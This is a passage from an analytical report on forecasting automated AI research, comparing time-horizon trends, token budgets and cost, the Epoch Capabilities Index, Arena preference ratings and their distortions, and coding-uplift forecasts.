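| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, so their small gains are no surprise. On HealthBench, though, models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Nobody can give an agent that kind of feedback on a research direction, so larger budgets will probably improve an Automated Coder more than they improve the research taste of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

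*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but the benefit of each further tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined, until starting again from scratch helped more than continuing the same run.

### What METR's runs allowed

In the original 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues set no time limit and a generous token limit. METR now limits both tokens and time, and checks after the runs whether the agent had enough tokens. The token limit varies by model. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million.

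METR is trying to find each model's plateau, the level beyond which more tokens hardly help. It reran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. GPT-5 may not have reached its plateau. METR's trend is therefore closer to showing what each model can do with as many tokens as it can use than to comparing models at equal budgets. Giving each model that many tokens gets harder as tasks lengthen. By AISI's fit, the 40-hour tasks at GPT-6 Astra's horizon would need several times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 had.

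### Separating better models from bigger budgets

Suppose the horizon h depends on the budget B and on how good the model is, A:

h = A × B^γ

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when the budget rises by 1%. Taking logarithms and comparing two dates gives

growth at a fixed budget = measured growth − γ × growth of the budget

with all three growth rates in doublings per year. AISI's results give a value for γ. A 20-fold increase in tokens produced a 7-fold increase in the horizon, so γ is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, read costs off one of METR's graphs. They come to about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, which makes γ about 0.3. (METR had only estimated GPT-5's price, but an error in the price would cancel out.) For Claude Opus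 4.5 beyond 8 million tokens, γ was close to zero.

The next table is illustrative. It assumes that the measured horizon has been doubling every four months, partly because evaluators kept raising the computation budget, and that the budget now stops growing. The horizon starts at 16 hours, and the threshold is 2,000 hours.

| Past growth of the budget | Wait if γ = 0.3 | Wait if γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
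| None | 28 months | 28 months |
| 2x a year | 31 months | 36 months |
| 4x a year | 35 months | 49 months |
| 10x a year | 42 months | 99 months |

A forecaster who extends the measured trend assumes that the budget will keep growing as it has. In the bottom row, the budget would be about 200 times larger by the time the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

Ord estimates that the tokens models generate per task rose about 100,000-fold in seven years, or 2.4 doublings a year. In METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year. If γ is 0.3, the extra tokens account for 0.7 of those doublings, and the remaining 1.1 would mean a doubling every 11 months at a fixed token budget. This probably overstates the tokens' contribution, because older models couldn't have used them. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that extra budget rarely changed the results until about November 2025, but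 models since then have made good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens.

So γ has been rising, and the fixed-budget growth rate depends on which budget the evaluator fixes, rather than being the single number the formula assumes. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Seven doublings would then take 9 to 12 months at the larger budget and 15 to 21 months at the smaller.

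These figures are roughly consistent. At the smaller budget the horizon doubles about 4.6 times a year, so a 60% steeper trend at the larger budget adds 2.8 doublings a year. The larger budget is 4.3 doublings above the smaller one. Dividing 2.8 by 4.3 gives a rise in γ of about 0.65 in a year, which would take it from almost zero to its present value, as AISI's account of November 2025 suggests. But the fit uses few models, and extending the same calculation another year would put γ at 1.3, which is hard to believe because *When Agents Slow Down* finds shrinking gains.

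### Horizons without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (June 2026) looked at the other extreme by measuring the horizons of models that have to answer without first writing out any reasoning. These horizons doubled about once a year, with a wide interval around the estimate.

At that pace, the seven doublings between 16 hours and 2,000 would take about seven years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would take 25 months. No company would forbid its research agents to reason, so the seven-year figure isn't a forecast of automated research. Bigger budgets also explain only part of the gap between the two trends. Companies trained their models to reason better too, and a model that gets more out of the same number of tokens has improved. But the slower trend shows what could happen if gains from reasoning ran out. A forecaster who expects the 3.6-month pace to last is assuming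 that models will keep benefiting from more tokens, or that some other source of progress will take over.

### Whether long runs are getting more expensive

More tokens cost more money, but a longer task is also worth more. Ord therefore looks at an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the number of hours the task takes a person. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same.

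Ord marked two points on each model's curve in METR's graph of horizon against spending. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest, and 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1% (γ = 1). At the "saturation point", which Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary, 1% more spending lengthens it by only 0.1% (γ = 0.1).

At their sweet spots, the cheapest models cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs near the plateau were much higher. GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case the gap between the METR trend and what companies can afford would keep growing. But the sample was small, and METR had estimated the prices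 of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a reply to Ord, uses METR's data on individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. It divides the cost of successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon by the cost of having a person do the same tasks. For recent leading models, the ratio is about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons lengthened.

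The two sides disagree mostly because they measure cost differently. Ord uses the spending limit, applied to every task, that a model needs to reach a given horizon. But METR's fitted horizon depends partly on successes with tasks much longer than the horizon. A few expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours raise GPT-5's 50% horizon, and Ord's method divides the limit needed for those tasks by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method GPT-5 needs a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, this method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

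The reply's measure is better for a company deciding whether to use agents, because the company pays for the tokens it uses, not for the token limit. The reply's 3% figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, but if half of attempts fail and each costs as much as a success, including them would only double the figure to 6%. A more serious problem is that models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length.

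A second test in the reply is less exposed to this. It counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and stays under a cost limit. With no limit, or with limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. Over seven doublings, that range is a difference of two months. Rising spending relative to human wages therefore explains little of the trend in these data. Whether this holds for tasks that take weeks or months is unknown.

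### How cost moves the date

An AI that can do research at ten times the cost of a person hasn't automated research in any practical sense, because a company would get more done by hiring people, though it might still pay extra for speed or secrecy, or because good researchers are scarce. The Automated Coder milestone accounts for cost by limiting the AI to 5% of the company's computing budget. A time horizon measured without a spending limit could therefore reach 2,000 hours before the milestone is met.

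How long the delay would last depends on how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated about 13-fold. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and cautioned that the fastest were recent and might not last.

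If the first AI to reach the threshold costs r times as much as a person, and costs fall by a factor of k each year, AI will match the cost of a person log r / log k years later.

| Cost when AI first reaches the threshold | Delay if costs fall 5x a year | Delay if costs fall 13x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human cost | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times human cost | 34 months | 22 months |

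A forecaster whose trend already has a cost limit, like those in the reply to Ord, would count this delay twice by adding it. The 13-fold fall also can't be used as the growth of the budget in the decomposition, because part of it comes from newer models that reach the old score with less computation, and A already counts that improvement.

The low cost of agents can also bring the date forward. If agents work at 3% of human cost, a company could spend 33 times as much on each task before a person became cheaper. With a γ of 0.65, that extra spending would make the horizon almost ten times longer, a gain of 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at METR's latest pace. With GPT-5's γ of 0.3, the gain would be about five months. Extra spending would add almost nothing for a model already on its plateau, as Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have been at 8 million tokens.

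## Composite benchmark indices

Measuring a longer time horizon means paying people to do longer tasks. A composite index avoids that expense by combining results from existing benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI draws on nearly 40 of them.

Combining benchmarks also widens the range of models that forecasters can compare. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Each benchmark separates models over only part of the capability range, so forecasters need several to draw a long trend line.

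### How the index is fitted

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

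Capabilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so the paper estimates them all at once by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 73% on a hard one, and a third model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, the third model's scores put the hard benchmark one unit above the easy one. Model B is therefore one unit more capable than model A.

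The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. With a capability of 2, a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, the value inside σ is 1 and the predicted score is 73%. Multiplying the capability and the difficulty by 20, adding 100 to each, and dividing the slope by 20 gives a capability of 140, a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and the predicted score is still 73%. The paper fixes the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. ECI uses the same approach with a different scaling, so the best models now score above 170.

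The choice of benchmarks matters more. Dropping benchmarks at random gave estimated growth rates mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions.

### The trend and the latest scores

The trend line is fitted to frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out. A single straight line rises by 0.55 units a year. A fit that allows the slope to change once places the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. Epoch AI reports growth of about 8 ECI points a year before the change and 15 after, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 22 ECI points. The speed-up is about 1.9-fold on either scale, because rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

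Growth in time horizons sped up at around the same time, but estimates of the size of the change vary. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a possible change from seven-month to four-month doublings, which is 75% faster. *METR Time Horizons* compares the original seven-month doublings with about 3.5 months for recent models, which is twice as fast.

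A break in the index is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. Rosetta Stone simulated data with no acceleration, and its method still found a break 38% of the time on average. The scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain. But the break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are a plausible cause, and the time-horizon data also suggest an acceleration.

The frontier line also combines models from different companies. In November 2026 a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* split the trend by company and found that each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The line can therefore change slope because one company speeds up and overtakes the others.

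| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the two latest scores in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that Claude Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, but caution that this is a single data point.

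A model's score can change after its release. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 but had a score of 169 in November 2026, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at 15 points a year. That month, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch AI calculates the index. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is better than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

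Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that a logistic curve never reaches 100%, so no finite capability corresponds to a perfect score. The new method's capability estimates therefore depend on the value substituted for 100%. With a slope of 2, substituting 99% puts the model 2.3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and substituting 99.9% puts it 3.5 units above. Results on harder benchmarks reduce this effect, but the best models have the most perfect scores.

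A single overall score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software. A forecaster interested in an Automated Coder (AC) would therefore have ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, reversing their order on the overall index.

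### Borrowing a threshold from time horizons

No ECI score corresponds to automated research, but comparing familiar models gives some sense of scale. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and at the pace since 2024, another gain of that size would take about 18 months. This doesn't show what an AI one or two such gains above GPT-5 could do. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, because ECI must give up an outside measure, such as hours of human work, to combine many benchmarks.

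Forecasters can get hours back by converting. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line predicted the horizons fairly well (R² of 0.85). By this formula, each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, and the horizon doubles about every 4 ECI points. A horizon of 2,000 hours corresponds to a capability of 4.4. The paper's straight trend line reaches that level in October 2028. At the faster pace since April 2024, GPT-5's successors would reach it in early 2028.

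This date assumes that the line continues far beyond the data, since GPT-5's horizon was only a few hours. Later models allow a rough check. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold, from 4 minutes to 40, while capability rose by 0.68 units, or about 15 ECI points, which is 4.5 points per doubling. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew 60-fold and the index rose by 26 points, again about 4.5 points per doubling. The close match is partly luck, because using GPT-6 Astra's original score of 166 gives 4 points per doubling, and METR measured its horizon on newer tasks. Still, there is no clear sign that the points per doubling have changed.

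The number of horizon doublings per ECI point may have changed after the 2024 speed-up. If the index sped up 1.9-fold and the horizon's doubling rate rose only 1.4-fold, each point has since added about a quarter fewer doublings. If the doubling rate rose 1.75-fold or twofold, as other estimates suggest, the number of doublings per point hardly changed.

### The same index line with three conversions

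If every index point multiplies the horizon by the same factor, a linear rise in the index implies exponential growth in the horizon, or superexponential growth if the factor increases as the index rises.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today, the index rises by 15 points a year, and the next doubling takes 4.5 points. With a constant factor, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which happens to be METR's latest figure. A threshold of 2,000 hours is 6.97 doublings, or 31 points, away. Now let each doubling need 10% fewer points than the one before. The geometric series from the *AI 2027* forecast gives

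4.5 × (1 − 0.9^6.97) / 0.1 = 23 points

The last column of the table instead lets each doubling need 10% more points.

| Threshold | Constant points per doubling | 10% fewer each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours | 25 months | 19 months | 34 months |
| 20,000 hours | 37 months | 24 months | 60 months |
| Infinite horizon | never | 36 months | never |

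All three columns use the same index line. Someone who extends ECI to avoid choosing between exponential and superexponential horizon growth still has to choose when converting points to hours. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon when comparing its trend with ECI, which makes the trend roughly straight but doesn't show that it will stay straight.

### How the AI Futures Model uses ECI

The AI Futures Project instead models ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. In August 2026, the project fitted the line to a current ECI of 161 points, growing by 15 points a year. Each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute therefore adds the same number of points, however capable AI already is.

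The project derives the threshold from another quantity, which is uplift in its preferred version and revenue or time horizon in the alternatives. Kokotajlo's simple uplift forecast puts the AC 21 months after August 2026. At 15 points a year, the index would gain 26 points over those 21 months, so the AC would correspond to an ECI of about 187. This score is as uncertain as the uplift forecast because it is derived from it.

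Treating 187 as a fixed threshold for the AC can give a very different date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and at 15 points a year the remaining 13 points would take about ten months. The AC would then arrive around September 2027 instead of May 2028. This date is right only if uplift has risen in step with the index since August, and ECI doesn't measure uplift.

### Testing the straight line

The assumption that ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute is partly true by definition. When researchers use ECI to judge which models are equally capable, a plot of ECI against effective compute reproduces the curve for one fixed set of algorithms trained at different scales, so the assumption holds only if that curve is straight.

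The Rosetta Stone paper estimated its slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 9 points in the first generation, 10 in the second and 6 in the third, after conversion to the ECI scale. The researchers were suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Four models per generation are too few to detect a slight curve, and the slopes differ enough between generations to make a single slope doubtful.

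The 2024 speed-up from 8 to 15 points a year is another test. At the average slope of 8.5 points per OOM, effective compute would have had to grow by 0.9 OOMs a year before the speed-up and 1.8 after it. If training compute kept to Epoch AI's trend of 4–5x a year, it grew by about 0.65 OOMs a year throughout. Efficiency gains would have had to supply the rest, rising from about 2x a year to 13x.

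That is possible, because training models to reason was a large improvement in method. *METR Time Horizons* takes this view of the similar speed-up in horizons, arguing that companies got the extra progress without increasing compute any faster. Alternatively, the new methods may have made each tenfold increase in compute worth more points, so the line would have no constant slope. The paper acknowledges that algorithmic progress could change the slope, but says there is too little data at different scales to check.

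The slope affects the date most when growth in training compute changes. If training compute grew 2x a year instead of 4.5x, effective compute would grow by 0.35 fewer OOMs a year, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. At 8.5 points per OOM, the index would rise 12 points a year instead of 15, and the 26 points to the AC would take 26 months instead of 21. In Kwa's model, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year. If that growth corresponds to 15 points a year, the slope is 13.6 points per OOM, and with the same slowdown the 26 points would take 31 months.

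### Anthropic's and METR's indices

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. Scores from separately fitted indices are interchangeable only if both use the same conventions, so a threshold of 187 on one may not represent the same capability level on the other. Ratios of growth rates are easier to compare, such as the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to nostalgebraist, the ordinary ECI also shows a speed-up of about that size.

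METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a capability index called the MCI alongside the time horizon. An index can help as models improve, because a joint fit of model capability and task difficulty can estimate difficulty from AI results alone. A year-long task could then be used to rank models without a person having to complete it first. Such a fit could also use quality scores for open-ended work, which have no natural equivalent in hours.

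## Arena ratings

Many requests to AI models, such as for advice or a short story, have no correct answer to score against. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, compares models on such requests by asking people which answer they prefer. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. In November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and about 3.1 million votes (Arena, 2026).

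### How votes become ratings

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference in strength:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena multiplies them by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, so that they look like chess ratings. Writing R for the rating, the formula becomes

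odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

A 400-point lead makes the exponent 1, so the odds are ten to one in A's favor and A wins 91% of the votes that pick a winner. A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to one, so A wins 64% of those votes.

The formula also predicts results between models that have not been compared directly. If model A beats model B 64% of the time and B beats model C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C. Multiplying the odds of those two results gives 3.16 to one, so A should beat C 76% of the time.

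Only differences between ratings appear in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ECI.

### Why a rising rating gives no date

The top text rating was 1451 in October 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, and 1527 in November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is a rise of about 70 points a year. At that rate, the top rating would reach 1600 in late 2027. A model with that rating would win about 60% of votes against the best model of November 2026, but that win rate doesn't show whether it could do AI research.

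Arena ratings, like indexes, have no threshold of their own, but the problem is worse for them because no arena rating marks the level of a human researcher. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only publicly available AI models. In chess, by contrast, people and programs can share a scale because they can play each other.

If Arena paid AI researchers to answer prompts anonymously and they earned a rating of 1450, the top model would win 61% of votes against them. Forecasters could then say when AI had overtaken researchers at answering Arena's prompts, but not when it would overtake them at research. In the data that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, with an average of 95 tokens per prompt and 269 per answer. To compare research ability, people and AI would have to submit finished projects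 for experts to judge against each other. For year-long projects, that would be about as expensive as measuring year-long time horizons.

Voters also limit what a rating can measure, because they can't reliably choose between two answers that are both beyond their competence. Suppose they can tell which answer is better on one prompt in ten and vote at random on the rest. A model that always gives the better answer wins every prompt they can judge and half of the others, or 55% overall. Its lead is 35 points, and further improvement can't increase it. If Arena counted only the prompts that voters could judge, winning 90% of them would give a lead of 382 points.

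In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a text rating of 1503, although Anthropic released them nine months apart and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI score. Anyone extending Anthropic's text ratings over those months would have found no progress. On the web development leaderboard, where voters can see whether a website works, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1824. Claude Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten, where the lowest rating was 1743. (凤凰网 warns that ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable.)

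In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate text ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that need the most expertise. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that this ranking separates models more sharply. Harder prompts help only if the people who write them can also judge the answers. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters mostly agreed with experts, but the models being compared were much weaker than current ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not performance on sustained work. The point about sustained work is hard to dispute because most Arena conversations are so short.

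The pool of models, prompts and voters also changes, while the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. Those win rates would put B 382 points above D on the first kind alone and 241 points below D on the second alone. The prompts shifted from the first kind to the second, and retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking of all four models.

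Arena's real prompts and the models it shows have also changed, so a model's rating can change even when the model stays the same. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

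Changes in voters seem to have distorted the ratings less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first vote. But ratings depend mainly on votes that pick a winner, and the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

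Chen and colleagues also found that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, a gain of roughly 220 rating points. Yet voters called both answers bad about as often in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%). So a forecaster can't use user satisfaction as the missing threshold, because users' standards rise as the models improve.

### Using ratings to forecast benchmark scores

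Ratings are more useful as a step towards predicting a score that has meaning outside the rating system. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings by release date to predict future ratings, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. The ratings' arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the forecast scores, because adding a constant to every rating would shift the line and the curve equally.

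The team compared this method with five others. Each predicted benchmark scores from either release date or training compute, whether directly, through the arena rating, or through PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The test used 38 models and six benchmarks, with the models sorted by date into four groups. The team fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the frontier scores in the next one. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

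| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used arena ratings for their forecasts because nearly every frontier model had one, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. The evidence for this choice is weak. Using the rating as an intermediate step improved forecasts from release dates but made forecasts from compute much worse. There were also few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months.

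They forecast three benchmarks for agents, in two versions. One assumed a simple scaffold, and the other used the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best public results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast |

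Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That is six points below the higher forecast, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. The lower forecast isn't directly comparable, because it left out gains from better scaffolds and from letting models reason for longer. The two forecasts differ by 33 points, so whether to include these gains mattered more than the choice between PC-1 and arena ratings.

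The RE-Bench forecast comes closest to a date for automated research. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach a score of 1, the human experts' baseline, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Human performance on RE-Bench's tasks sets this threshold, so the Arena rating only helps to estimate when AI will reach it. Matching experts on these tasks is also a much weaker milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher.

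The method works only while a given rating keeps corresponding to the same benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues warn that ratings have meaning only relative to the pool in which Arena calculated them. With the text ratings of November 2026, their method would predict the same agent scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Private testing and answer style

Companies can also raise their ratings by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Because each score is partly luck, the highest of several is too high on average. When the team submitted two identical copies of one model, they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two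 scores' confidence intervals overlapped. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions.

The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

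The top-rated of several versions may lead because of luck or because voters really prefer it. If 50 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 11 points too high, and later votes will correct it. If 20 versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 27 points, the best will be about 50 points above the average, and later votes will confirm that lead. At 70 points a year, 11 points equal two months of progress and 50 points equal almost nine months.

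A version of a model that voters prefer may not be more capable. In April 2025, the operator said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower (Willison, 2025).

Training on Arena's data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data, then compared them with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, equivalent to a gain of about 200 rating points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objected that an AI judge had scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't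 show that human voters would respond the same way. The gain would probably also be smaller for leading companies, which already have plenty of such data.

Arena corrects for some biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. A term for answer length, for example, can account for votes that a model wins just by writing more. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in votes from ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Such terms can correct only for features that Arena measures, and a persuasive tone is harder to measure than length.

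Since the dispute, Arena has started labelling the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release, and publishing a list of retired models. It also now gives less weight to frequent pairings, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. But companies may still test several versions privately, with no fixed limit, and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for Arena to publish every score. Arena also has a growing business selling evaluations, with annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

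In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that uses signals of whether the work was useful, such as whether users download the files, complain or ask the agent to try again, as well as votes. The agents' tasks are closer to research than a short chat is. However, Arena changed how it calculates two of the signals in September and October 2026, so measuring a trend requires scores that Arena has recalculated under the new definitions. The leaderboard still compares AI models only with one another, so it has no human level to use as a threshold.

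## Speed-up of researchers and company revenue

An AI company can also judge AI by how much faster its engineers work with it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using this speed-up, called coding uplift, and the leading AI developer's revenue to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. Until then its model had relied on time horizons.

### Why the project wanted another unit

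Lifland and colleagues wanted a unit whose threshold and trend were less disputed than those of the time horizon. The horizon needed for an AC is uncertain. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time.

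How much uplift an AC would give is easier to argue about. By Kwa's formula, people still have to do 5% of the original coding work at an uplift of 20x, and 3% at 32x. The project's full model puts the AC at 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the model leaves out that AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Choosing 32x instead would require 0.7 more doublings of (uplift minus one), which adds three and a half months at five months per doubling.

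The shape of the trend also matters less for uplift, because uplift needs fewer doublings. Kokotajlo's rise from 2x to 20x takes 21 months if uplift minus one doubles every five months, and 18 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The same change shortened the wait for a 2,000-hour time horizon by eight months, and the wait for a 200,000-hour horizon by 27 months. However, Lifland and colleagues expect uplift to accelerate near the AC, when AI becomes able to do the last few coding tasks. They also concede that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift.

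### From 2x to 20x

The simple version of the method has three parameters: today's uplift U, the doubling time D of uplift minus one, and the uplift at which the AC arrives. After t months,

uplift = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t/D)

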